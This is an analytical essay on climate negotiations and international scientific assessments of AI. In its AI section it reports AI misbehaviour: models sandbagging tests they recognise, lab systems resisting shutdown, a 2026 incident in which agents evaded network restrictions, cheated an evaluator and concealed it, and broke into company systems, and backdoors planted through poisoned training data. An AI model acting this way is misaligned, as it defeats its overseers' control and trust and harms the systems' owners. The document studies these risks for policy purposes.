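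The latest annual conference, COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, ended on 22 November 2026 without a main political decision. A small group of countries used the consensus rule to block any wording on fossil fuels (European Parliament Research, *COP31 climate change conference*, 2026). The European Union, Britain and several countries vulnerable to climate change then rejected the weaker text (Carbon Brief, *COP31*, 2026). Chatterjee and Kung blame the Europeans in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (2026), written for Third World Network, which campaigns on behalf of developing countries. They say many of those countries would have accepted the text despite its weak terms on finance.

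Delegates agreed on 36 other agenda items, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*, although Carbon Brief judged several of the outcomes limited or procedural. The New Indian Express' *Climate deal collapses in chaotic end to COP31* (2026) also listed divisions over climate science itself among the causes of the collapse. A month before the collapse, governments had failed to agree on a timetable for the next IPCC reports.

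The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares governments' pledges with climate goals every year. Its 2026 report, summarised in Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), concludes that warming will exceed 1.5 °C. To hold the peak to 1.7 or 1.8 °C and bring the temperature back down by 2100, the world would have to cut emissions from 2025 levels by 18 percent by 2030 and 45 percent by 2035. If governments kept every pledge, emissions would fall by only 5 to 8 percent by 2030 and 11 to 15 percent by 2035. ABC News' *UN projections say world is losing ground* (2026) puts warming by 2100 at 2.6 °C if countries keep their pledges and 2.8 °C under current policies.

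### What the 1.5 °C report changed

The Paris conference had asked the IPCC for a report on 1.5 °C of warming. The report, published in October 2018, found that holding warming to that level would mean cutting carbon dioxide emissions by about 45 percent from 2010 levels by 2030 and to net zero around 2050.

Britain provides the clearest evidence that this finding changed a policy. A week after the report appeared, the government cited it in asking its official climate advisers whether the existing target, an 80 percent cut by 2050, was still enough. They recommended net zero, which became law in June 2019. School strikes and street protests also put pressure on ministers that spring, but they began to have an effect only after the government had asked for advice.

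The report also changed the language of the negotiations. At Glasgow in 2021, nearly 200 governments recognised that the 1.5 °C goal required a 45 percent cut in global carbon dioxide emissions by 2030 and net zero around mid-century. They adopted the IPCC's numbers for the world as a whole, but no government was responsible for a particular share of the cut.

### Ten countries that agree on every number

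Suppose ten countries can each cut one unit of emissions. Each cut has a cost of 1, which the country making the cut pays, and gives each of the ten countries a benefit of 0.3. Each cut therefore brings the ten countries a total benefit of 3 for a cost of 1. All ten governments accept these figures.

| Other countries that cut | This country's payoff if it cuts | Its payoff if it does not |
|---|---|---|
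| 0 | −0.7 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 2.0 | 2.7 |

Whatever the others do, a country is 0.7 better off if it does not cut emissions. So no country cuts and each gets 0, although each would have got 2 if all had cut. Economists call this a prisoners' dilemma. It arises whenever a cut costs more than the benefit to the country making it but less than the total benefit to all countries. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) uses this condition as the starting point for its model of climate talks.

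More alarming science may not help. If researchers found that each cut prevents twice as much damage, the benefit of a cut would rise to 0.6 for each country and 6 for the world. But a country making a cut would still lose 0.4, because the cut costs it 1. It would gain only if its own benefit rose above 1 or the cost fell below its benefit.

The example exaggerates the problem by making all the countries the same size. A very large emitter keeps more of the benefit of its own cuts, and might find some of them worthwhile regardless of what other countries do. The example also leaves out most of what governments argue about.

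### Who should pay

Climate change will harm some countries more than others. Marshall Burke and colleagues estimated in 2015 that economic productivity peaks at an average annual temperature of about 13 °C, so warming would badly hurt hot countries such as India and might benefit cold ones such as Russia. Other economists have found that such estimates depend heavily on the choice of statistical model, which makes the gains to cold countries doubtful. The cost of cutting emissions also varies, since Saudi Arabia would lose oil revenue and India gets most of its electricity from coal. A government that expects small damage and large costs can accept every sentence of an IPCC summary and still want a weak treaty.

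Historical responsibility is a dispute about fairness, and better data do little to resolve it. The United States has produced roughly a quarter of all the carbon dioxide ever emitted by burning fossil fuels, more than any other country, while China now emits more than twice as much each year as the United States. Both governments can accept these figures, but they disagree about which one should determine who pays. Delegates had the same disagreement when they removed the emissions figures from the IPCC's 2014 summary.

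Governments may also worry about relative gains, meaning whether a rival benefits more than they do. In the example, suppose nine countries cut emissions and the tenth is exempt. The nine get 1.7 each and the exempt country gets 2.7. A country among the nine that cares only about its own payoff prefers this to no agreement. But if the exempt country is its rival and it subtracts the rival's payoff from its own, it gets −1 and prefers no agreement. If all ten cut emissions, they all get the same payoff.

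The Senate's vote against exempting China and India fits this explanation, as does Donald Trump's 2012 claim that the Chinese had invented global warming to make American manufacturing uncompetitive. But a senator who feared only that American workers would suffer as factories moved abroad would have voted the same way. Washington and Beijing could plausibly be concerned about relative gains, but that concern is hard to separate from ordinary concern about costs.

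### Opposition at home

In a letter to senators in March 2001, Bush gave several reasons for opposing Kyoto, including its cost and "the incomplete state of scientific knowledge". His administration then asked the US National Academy of Sciences to review the evidence. In June the academy reported that human activities were causing greenhouse gases to accumulate and temperatures to rise. Bush cited the report in a speech five days later, but he stressed the remaining uncertainties and called Kyoto "fatally flawed". He still opposed the treaty after the academy had addressed one of his stated objections, so scientific doubt was probably not the deciding reason.

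Some of the doubt came from people who privately knew that the science was stronger than they claimed. The Global Climate Coalition, an American lobby group for oil, coal, car and other companies, argued through the 1990s that the science was too uncertain to justify cuts. In 1995 its own technical advisers wrote in an internal draft that the basis for a human effect on the climate was well established and "cannot be denied". Further research was unlikely to change the group's position, since its public statements did not depend on what its advisers believed.

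The campaign's effect is harder to judge. It gave reluctant politicians an argument, and may have kept voters from demanding more action. But senators who accepted the science joined the unanimous Senate vote of 1997. People can also oppose climate policies without doubting climate change. In 2018 the French government abandoned a planned rise in fuel tax after the "yellow vest" protests, which were mainly about the cost of living.

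American climate policy changed direction with the party in the White House in 2001, 2009, 2017, 2021 and 2025, while the IPCC's conclusion that humans are causing climate change has only become firmer. This pattern is hard to explain if scientific confidence drives policy. It also affects what other countries expect of the United States, because an American promise may last only until the next election. Eighteen members of the House of Representatives went to Antalya to press for renewed cooperation, EconoTimes reported, but they could not change the country's status.

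### Weak penalties and distant benefits

Under the Kyoto Protocol, countries that missed their emissions targets were supposed to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus 30 percent. A country could avoid this by withdrawing. Canada had ratified the protocol and accepted the science behind it, but its emissions rose far above its target. It announced its withdrawal in December 2011 and faced no penalty. The Paris Agreement has no penalty for missing a pledge.

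In the ten-country example, any penalty above 0.7 for refusing to cut would make cutting the better choice. Barrett and Dannenberg point to trade restrictions like those that helped enforce the ozone agreement. The nearest equivalent for climate is the European Union's border levy, which charges importers for the emissions from making steel, cement and some other goods. Developing countries criticised the levy in Antalya as a unilateral trade measure, so a penalty that encourages some countries to cut may also make them less willing to sign a common text.

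In principle, countries could enforce emissions cuts without trade measures. Because they meet every year, they could all agree to stop cutting if one of them cheats. In the example, a cheat would gain 0.7 once and then lose 2 in every later year, so even fairly impatient governments should keep their word. But carrying out the threat would damage the climate for the countries making it, so a cheat could reasonably expect them to forgive it.

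The slow effect of emissions cuts further weakens the incentive to make them. According to Eco-Business' *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C*, five years of global emissions at the current level add about 0.1 °C to peak warming. A government that makes costly cuts will see almost no effect on the climate before the next election.

Suppose a cut in emissions costs 1 now and brings the world a gain of 3 in 50 years. If governments discount future benefits by 3 percent a year (dividing by 1.03 for each year of delay), that gain is worth only 0.68 today, so even a world government would not make the cut. At 1 percent a year, the gain is worth 1.82 and the cut is well worth making. Climate scientists can estimate when the damage will come, but the choice between 1 and 3 percent depends largely on how much people should give up for their descendants.

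### Experiments with a catastrophe threshold

The argument so far assumes that each cut in emissions prevents the same amount of damage. But climate change may also have thresholds beyond which ice sheets collapse or other abrupt changes begin. Barrett, in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, argues that if countries know where a threshold lies, and the benefit of not crossing it far exceeds the cost, "nature herself enforces an agreement". A country whose cut is needed to avoid crossing the threshold would hurt itself by refusing.

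Barrett and Dannenberg tested the idea in 2012 with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, divided into 40 groups of ten. The rules were as follows:

- Each player could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1. The chips stood for cuts in emissions, although the students were not told the game had anything to do with climate.
- Every chip paid €0.05 to each of the ten players.
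- If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15.
- Players first proposed a group total and pledged a personal contribution. Neither was binding. They then chose in private how many chips to buy.

If everyone buys 15 chips, the group just reaches 150 and each player has spent €6. A player who instead buys none saves €6 but loses €15.75, so nobody has a reason to cheat as long as they expect the others to pay.

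In another version, a computerised wheel set the threshold after the players had bought their chips, with every number between 100 and 200 equally likely. Once a group has bought all 100 cheap chips, the next one costs €1. It reduces the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to each player, and pays each of them the usual 5 cents. The buyer therefore spends €1 to gain 20 cents, while the group gains €2. The players again face a prisoners' dilemma, even though the average threshold is still 150.

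The researchers also varied the loss, between €10 and €20, with the threshold either known or unknown.

| What players did not know | Average total proposed | Average total pledged | Average total bought | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the loss | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

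Uncertainty about how severe the catastrophe would be did not hurt cooperation. But players who did not know the threshold that would trigger it pledged more chips than players who did, and then bought only about half as many as those players bought. When the threshold was known, 98 percent of players bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. When only the threshold was unknown, 82 percent bought fewer than they had pledged, and when the size of the loss was also unknown, 75 percent did. Two groups failed to reach a known threshold, each because one player broke a pledge.

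A follow-up by the same researchers, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, examined how much uncertainty would ruin cooperation. By the arithmetic above, a self-interested player should buy an expensive chip only if the possible thresholds span fewer than about 16 chips. The results fit this prediction well. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, report that no group avoided catastrophe when the range was 140 to 160 chips, and 40 percent did when it was 145 to 155.

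Hurlstone and colleagues then ran an experiment closer to real negotiations, in which warnings arrive late. They had 240 people in Australia play a game in groups of six over ten rounds. Each round, players decided how much of a $40 endowment to contribute, and they lost 90 percent of what they had left if the group's total contributions fell short of a threshold. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. Others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240, and some of these learned halfway through that the range was narrower.

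| Information about the threshold | Average chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|
| $120 from the start | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | 42% |
| Narrowed halfway to $84–$156 | 38% |
| Narrowed halfway to $108–$132 | 61% |

The narrower warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game. But with only ten groups in each version, the rise from 42 to 61 percent could have been due to chance. Only two of the ten groups given the narrower warning contributed the $132 that would have made them safe.

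The players in these experiments were students with equal wealth and equal exposure to loss, playing for small sums, and they did not have to answer to voters. The experiments still offer a good explanation for why governments in the real talks set a goal, pledge too little to reach it and may then deliver less than they pledged. The Copenhagen Accord described 2 °C as "the scientific view", but Hurlstone and colleagues say there is no scientific agreement that danger begins at that temperature. One estimate of the carbon dioxide level that would endanger the polar ice sheets runs from 350 to 550 parts per million, or 22 percent either side of the midpoint. In the follow-up experiment, a range of 7 percent either side was already too wide for players to cooperate reliably. Barrett and Dannenberg think much of the uncertainty about climate thresholds cannot be reduced.

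Even an uncertain threshold may be better than none. Hurlstone and colleagues cite earlier work in which players contributed more when facing an uncertain threshold than when damage rose gradually. The 2 °C goal may therefore have done some good despite its weak scientific basis.

### When learning makes a deal harder

Players who learned the threshold all learned the same fact about a shared danger. Governments can also learn which of them will suffer most, and some economic models suggest this makes agreement harder. The argument is that people find it easier to agree on a fair rule when they don't know whether they will win or lose from it, a condition economists call a veil of uncertainty.

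Kolstad (2005), in *Piercing the Veil of Uncertainty in Transboundary Pollution Agreements*, models two countries. Each country's payoff is

θQ − q²/2

where Q is the two countries' total cuts, q is the country's own cut, and θ is how much it benefits from each unit of the total. (Kolstad also lets costs differ between the countries.) Before they learn their own θ, both expect it to be 0.5. Suppose they then discover that A's is 0.9 and B's is only 0.1. The table shows what each country gains if the two make the cuts that are best for them jointly, compared with each acting alone.

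| | A's gain | B's gain | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| After learning | 0.805 | −0.395 | 0.41 |

After learning, cooperation is worth more in total, but B will refuse unless A pays it at least 0.395. Kolstad uses the size of this payment to measure how hard it is to agree, and finds that on average it is larger after countries learn who benefits. The size matters because such payments are often difficult to make. If they were easy, A could compensate B and still gain. Kolstad notes that one of the main US objections to the Kyoto Protocol was that it would in effect have sent money to Russia.

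Na and Shin (1998) modeled three countries that are free to leave an agreement. Finus and Pintassilgo (2010) explain and extend the model in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*. Members choose the cuts that are best for the group, while a country outside chooses what is best for itself. Suppose all three countries expect a θ of 2 in the payoff formula above. Each gets 18 if they all cooperate. A country that leaves also gets 18, because it makes smaller cuts and still benefits from those of the other two. The model assumes that a country stays if it has nothing to gain by leaving.

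Now suppose the three countries learn that their true values are 1, 2 and 3. The country with the lowest value gets 0 inside the agreement and 10.5 outside, so it leaves. The middle country then gets 9.5 if it stays with the highest-value country and 10 if it leaves, so it leaves too and the agreement collapses.

Finus and Pintassilgo show that the effect of learning on cooperation depends on what countries learn. In their model, with four or more countries, three will cooperate if they don't know who benefits most, but only two if they do. If countries are uncertain only about the total benefit, which all share equally, learning does not reduce the number that cooperate and makes everyone better off on average. If countries can compensate each other and there are at least nine of them, learning who benefits most can increase cooperation, because countries that differ more have more to gain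 from dividing the work efficiently.

These models are not a good reason to keep governments ignorant. In the three-country example, all three countries stay in the agreement only because the model assumes that an indifferent country will stay. The models also predict coalitions of two or three countries, while nearly every country joined the Paris Agreement, which demanded very little of them. Governments have also never been very uncertain about their own interests when negotiating about climate, since oil exporters knew in 1992 that they stood to lose. The European sulphur negotiators reached their 1994 agreement using a model that showed who would pay and who would benefit. Kolstad cites research by the economist Richard Cooper that contradicts the models. Cooper studied a century of public health agreements and found that countries rarely cooperated systematically while the benefits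 were uncertain.

### Whether the science worked slowly

Climate science may have influenced policy mainly by lowering the price of wind and solar power, rather than by changing what governments would offer each other. Scientists warned of the danger, and some governments responded by subsidising wind and solar. Manufacturers then learned to make the equipment more cheaply, and other countries bought it because it was cheap.

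In the ten-country example, if the cost of a cut falls from 1 to 0.25, each country spends less on its own cut than the 0.3 it gains from it. Every country then cuts emissions without a treaty, a penalty or any trust in the others.

There is good evidence that something like this has begun. Average growth in global emissions slowed from 1.7 percent a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8 percent since 2016, according to Carbon Brief's account of the UNEP report. According to UNEP's own summary, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), wind and solar power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts since 2015, and climate policies have had real effects on emissions. Sadasivam's *2025* (2025) describes how other countries, led by China, raced to build renewables in 2025 while the United States retreated from climate policy.

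The science's share of the credit is less clear. Germany subsidised solar power partly out of concern about the climate, but also because many Germans wanted to replace nuclear power. China's reasons included city smog, dependence on imported fuel and the chance to dominate a new industry. All these pressures were already strong when China made its 2014 announcement with Washington. Still, without the climate findings there would have been much less reason to pay for solar power in the 1990s and 2000s, when it was far more expensive than coal.

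The objection therefore successfully defends climate science, and it also explains some of the movement in national pledges, since governments promise more when cutting emissions costs less. It gives less support to the hope that a shared finding will produce a bargain, because this route works by making a bargain less necessary. The route has also been slow. Emissions in 2025 were about the same as in 2024, although they needed to be falling quickly, and cheap solar panels do little to cut emissions from cement works or long-haul flights.

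### What more certainty could settle

More certainty would help most with dangers that countries share. If scientists could place a catastrophic threshold within a narrow range, fear of crossing it might keep countries in an agreement. Better measurements of emissions would make broken pledges easier to prove, though other governments would still have to be willing to penalize them. Firmer evidence can also persuade officials and voters who sincerely doubt the science. By 2026, such doubt was a smaller obstacle in most governments than the cost of cutting emissions, with the United States an important exception.

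Research on which countries climate change will harm most could help or hinder agreement on climate policy. It gives badly exposed countries a stronger reason to act, but it also shows other countries how little they stand to gain from acting. Its effect therefore depends on whether the exposed countries can and will pay the others to act.

Better climate science would not settle how much weight to give past emissions or people not yet born, bind the next American president, or compensate a coal miner. Nor would it remove the advantage of letting others cut first. Knowing the threshold helped players avoid catastrophe in the Magdeburg experiment, but the conditions were favourable, since safety cost each player €6 and failure cost €15. If safety had cost €20, the students could rationally have let the catastrophe happen even if they knew exactly where the threshold was.

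## International scientific reports on AI, 2023 to 2026

Two international groups of scientists now assess AI for governments. One, with a secretariat inside the British government, has published the *International AI Safety Report* since 2024. The other is a United Nations panel that began work in 2026. Unlike the IPCC, neither has to agree its wording with government delegates, so both can publish much faster, but governments never formally accept their findings.

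### From Bletchley to New Delhi

In November 2023 Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that singled out risks from the most capable AI models. Governments at the summit also backed a scientific report on those risks, and Britain asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, to chair it. The resulting series of reports covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task.

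- In May 2024 the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024) appeared as an interim version with 75 contributing experts. It included a section of differing views, in which one adviser objected that the language could make humanity's outlook seem bleak whatever anyone did.
- In January 2025, 96 experts published the first full edition ahead of a summit in Paris. They had stopped writing on 5 December, and Bengio had to add a note about o3, an OpenAI model whose early test results had come out since then.
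- In October 2025 a short update covered "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.
- In November 2025 a second update dealt with safeguards. It described research in which about 250 malicious documents in a model's training data were enough to plant hidden behaviour.
- In February 2026 Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second full edition, ahead of a summit in New Delhi.

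More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition, with guidance from over 100 experts. The writers narrowed its scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition had covered. They did this partly to complement the UN panel's work.

### The UN panel

On 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI without a vote. According to Minkara (2026), the idea came from a group advising Secretary-General António Guterres, which had concluded that international discussions of AI needed a scientific basis. The same resolution, 79/325, set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting where governments discuss the panel's annual reports. Before the first meeting, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance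 2026* (2026) observed that national efforts to govern AI were multiplying while global coordination remained limited and uneven.

More than 2,600 people applied to join the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Guterres proposed 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed them for three years. The panel's preliminary report (2026) lists two members each from the United States, China and Germany, one from Russia and 33 from other countries. Bengio also co-chairs this panel, with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner.

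The members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026 and released their *Preliminary Report* on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The first Global Dialogue followed in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. On 21 September the panel published its first thematic brief, a shorter study of a single issue. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027, and the *Preliminary Report*'s page lists the next Dialogue for May 2027 in New York.

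### Advice without approval

The table compares the two bodies with the IPCC.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | More than 30 writers under Bengio | The 40 members | Hundreds of volunteer scientists |
| Selection | Britain chose the chair; governments nominate advisers | The Secretary-General proposes members; the General Assembly appoints them | Governments and observer organisations nominate; elected scientists choose |
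| Government review | Nominees comment on a draft | The UN has no right of review | Governments comment on drafts |
| Approval | None | None | Delegates agree each line of the summary |
| Evidence | Existing research, with comments from companies | Existing research, company disclosures and outside investigations | Existing research |
| Speed | Yearly, with updates | Yearly, with briefs | Several years per assessment |
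| Mandate | Frontier capabilities, risks and safeguards | Opportunities, risks and effects, except military ones | Climate science, impacts and responses |

All three bodies avoid telling governments what to do, but only the IPCC's summaries are formally accepted by governments. The advisers whom governments nominate to Bengio's report only comment on a draft, and the writers can reject their comments. The report also carries a disclaimer that its text does not necessarily represent the views of any supporting government.

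Members of the UN panel are further removed from their governments. They serve in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government, so what the two Chinese citizens on the panel sign binds China no more than any other scientific paper they write.

This makes it doubtful that either series still counts as a joint technical assessment between the main AI rivals. The January 2025 safety report came closest, because the United States and China had both nominated advisers. The UN panel's findings would qualify only if the rival governments formally accepted them, and the panel's procedure does not include that step.

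The UN panel also cannot examine how the rivals' armed forces might use AI, because the resolution limits it to "the non-military domain". Its members take this to exclude the military aspects of biological and chemical risks. The panel can therefore say little about who would win a conflict. It is better placed to study dangers that all countries share, such as an advanced AI system that nobody can control.

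### Rising scores and open futures

The two bodies broadly agree on recent progress. In February Bengio and his co-writers reported that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, could reliably complete some programming jobs that take a person about half an hour. A year earlier the figure had been under 10 minutes. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assembled results from several difficult tests in its July report:

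| Test | Earlier best score | Best score by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 36% in 2023 | About 95% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 19% in January 2025 | 88% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 8%, 16 months earlier | 45% |

Test scores can overstate or understate a model's abilities. Its training data may have included the answers, which raises its score. Or it may recognise a test and do worse on purpose, which hides a dangerous ability. Once the best models score nearly 100 percent, the test can no longer show which of them is better.

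Forecasts are more sensitive to small differences. The UN panel cited research in which the length of software tasks that agents can complete doubled every four to seven months. If an agent can complete a one-hour task today, a doubling time of seven months implies tasks of about 11 hours in two years, while a doubling time of four months implies tasks of 64 hours.

Bengio and colleagues thought AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or stop for lack of data or energy, continue at its current pace, or accelerate dramatically if AI began to speed up AI research. They drew on new work by the Forecasting Research Institute and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The OECD had divided the same range into four scenarios, with stalling and slowing as separate cases.

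Five months later, the UN panel wrote that progress had not slowed and might be accelerating. It noted that developers were reportedly using AI to write 75 percent of their new code, which some forecasters expect to speed up progress further. But the panel's own forecast was vaguer than the safety report's. It expected early agents in the "short term", networks of agents in the "medium term" and self-improving agents in the "long term", but gave no dates or probabilities.

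These passages are easy to accept but hard to use because they give no probabilities. Unlike the IPCC's "very likely", the word "plausible" has no numerical definition. An American official who gives dramatic acceleration a 5 percent chance and a Chinese official who gives it 80 percent could both call it plausible.

### Loss of control, before and after July 2026

The first full International AI Safety Report described loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. It found broad agreement that the systems of the time could not cause this. The February 2026 report still judged that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities, although these were improving. It also warned that models were increasingly able to tell tests from real use, so developers might miss dangerous abilities before release.

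The UN panel was blunter in July, writing that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems were lacking and that AI systems in laboratory experiments had broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI then had a real case to study in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests. Between May and July 2026, agents there got around network restrictions and communicated between runs that were supposed to be separate. They also cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the panel's summary of the September brief, no human directed the individual steps.

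Bengio said researchers had long warned of three conditions for loss of control: a goal that conflicts with what people intend, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. In his view, all three had now occurred together outside a laboratory. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), gives two readings of the incident. The obvious one is that people neglected basic cybersecurity, and the more worrying one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide what they do.

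Better network security would fix most of the problem if the first reading fully explains the incident, but more capable agents may find ways around the new security if the second is also right. The incident is not enough to determine which reading is closer to the truth for future systems, because people eventually stopped these agents. The panel did not estimate the probability or date of a severe loss of control.

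### Where the experts disagree

Experts disagree most about how likely humans are to lose control of AI. The January 2025 safety report described some experts as finding it implausible, some as thinking it likely, and others as giving it a modest probability but considering it serious enough to need attention. In September 2026, despite new evidence about how AI agents behave, the UN panel wrote that some experts still found human extinction or marginalisation plausible while others dismissed it as highly unlikely, and that no reliable estimate existed.

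Economists disagree about how much AI will affect growth. The UN panel cited forecasts ranging from a productivity gain of less than 1 percent over ten years to a tenfold rise in output under full automation, with sharply lower wages. In a large survey, economists' median forecast for US productivity growth was 1.2 percent a year by 2030, or 1.9 to 2.0 percent if AI advanced rapidly. Most of the disagreement remained when the experts assumed the same rate of AI progress, because they differed mainly over how labour markets would absorb it. A better forecast of AI capabilities would therefore not resolve much of the disagreement.

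The evidence on jobs is mixed too. Employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by about 15 percent relative to others, while Danish data showed almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. The panel treated this difference as a sign that national institutions matter.

The panel's procedure conceals some disagreements among its members. They affirm a "broad consensus", but none of them has to endorse every point, so readers can't tell whether all 40 supported a sentence or whether, for example, the Chinese and American members disagreed about it. Governments would learn more if the panel printed signed dissents, like the one in the 2024 interim report.

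### Washington says no

The Biden administration signed the Bletchley declaration and took part in the first safety report, which came out in January 2025, nine days after Donald Trump took office. The 2026 edition names 29 countries that nominated advisers, including China but not the United States or Russia. Bengio confirmed that the US government had commented on drafts but declined to back the final version.

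American officials explained their objections to the UN panel more fully. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI". The General Assembly approved the panel's members on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. China, Russia and many American allies voted in favour. The American diplomat Lauren Lovelace called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and said that AI governance was "not a matter for the UN to dictate".

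The objection is mistaken about the panel itself, whose members cannot dictate anything and whose mandate bars them from prescribing policy. It is more convincing as a prediction of what might follow. At the launch of the preliminary report, Guterres told governments "do not wait", according to UN News (2026). On 23 November he called for a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). A government that opposes international regulation can reasonably see the panel as a first step towards it. But none of the American statements identified an error in the science, and the vote took place before the panel had written anything.

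For the same reason, the vote does not show that China or Russia accepts the panel's findings. They gave up little by supporting the panel, because it cannot look into their military programmes and they can ignore what it publishes.

### Four complaints about the reports

Critics disagree about whether the UN panel should be more or less political. Tony Oweke, a former AI negotiator for 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments need assessments that account for political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) had earlier described this task as a balance between rigour and legitimacy in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*.

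The panel's membership leans more towards legitimacy than expertise. By its own figures, American and Chinese institutions produced 94 of the 107 notable AI models of 2025, or 88 percent, but only 10 percent of its members come from those two countries. But nationality is a poor guide to expertise. Silvio Savarese, from Italy, is chief scientist at the American software company Salesforce, and Jian Wang founded the cloud computing business of China's Alibaba. Such careers give members knowledge that the panel needs but also raise questions about independence. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, complained that the panel had not shown how it secures its independence. Its rule against taking instructions only partly answers this, since members can favour an industry without being told to.

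Reliance on companies is the more serious weakness. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI acknowledges that government experts for the most part see only the test data that developers choose to share, so assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". For the September brief it used disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, but also an independent investigation by METR, an American research organisation that tests AI systems. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed the 2026 safety report. No Chinese developer did, although Zhipu had reviewed the previous edition. Most of the detailed evidence about frontier AI therefore comes from one side. In 1959 Soviet scientists could dismiss new findings on underground explosions partly because all the new nuclear data came from American tests, and Chinese officials could now make a similar objection.

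Other critics think the UN panel understates developers' responsibility. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, compares the panel's definition of AI with earlier ones and finds that definitions have gradually stopped mentioning the people who design and train the systems. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, say the September brief presented corporate misconduct as a technical mystery. They argue that the agents did what their developer had built them to do, and that making companies legally liable would be a better remedy than technical fixes.

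The charge is partly unfair. The same critics quote a passage where the panel attributes the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices" about training and access. The panel also discussed liability, though it saw difficulties in proving causation and defining reasonable care. But the emphasis matters for international bargaining. Washington and Beijing can each regulate their own companies if the danger comes mainly from carelessness, but if it comes from training methods that developers everywhere use, each government also has to worry about the other's companies.

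Finally, the two bodies overlap. Bengio belongs to both, and the panel members Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf are senior advisers to the safety report. The UN panel repeatedly cites that report, including for the "evidence dilemma" that both emphasise, in which governments need evidence before they act but may get it too late. Some duplication is harmless, and the bodies have divided up part of the work, but their agreement can look like independent confirmation. Soviet and American studies of nuclear winter had the same weakness when both started from American estimates of smoke.

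### Signs of influence on governments

The clearest change in a government's position was the American retreat from the safety report, which the arrival of a new president explains better than the report's findings do. China voted for the UN panel before the panel had produced any findings, so they can't explain its vote.

The European Union offers a more promising case. Bengio chaired one of the groups that drafted its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. The code calls for developers of the most capable models to assess the risk of losing control. This resembles the route that Haas described, in which experts gain influence by taking up official roles. But the EU had already called for such a code in a 2024 law, so the report may at most have affected its contents. Bengio could also have given the same advice without chairing an international report.

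Ministers have paid attention to the safety report. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026) records that Singapore's minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, discussed it on a panel with Bengio at the New Delhi summit. But a public discussion can't show whether the report persuaded anyone. Better evidence would be a government citing the report when it reconsiders a policy, as the British government cited the IPCC when it requested new advice on its climate target in 2018.

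Guterres's call in November came two months after the panel's brief on the Hugging Face incident. But he had been urging governments to regulate AI for years, and the incident had been public since the summer. If a government now reverses its position on international oversight, the incident will be a strong alternative to the brief as an explanation.

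## AI risk in talks between Washington and Beijing, 2023 to 2026

In 2026 the United States refused to endorse the international reports on AI, but that September it agreed with China to discuss AI risks and set up a channel for AI incidents. Earlier contacts on AI between the two governments had been brief, and the agreement left almost all the technical questions open.

### From Bletchley to Lima

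Both governments signed the Bletchley declaration in November 2023, accepting that the most capable AI models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration gave no probability for such harm and proposed no way of measuring it. Two weeks later, President Joe Biden and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, agreed to start official talks on AI.

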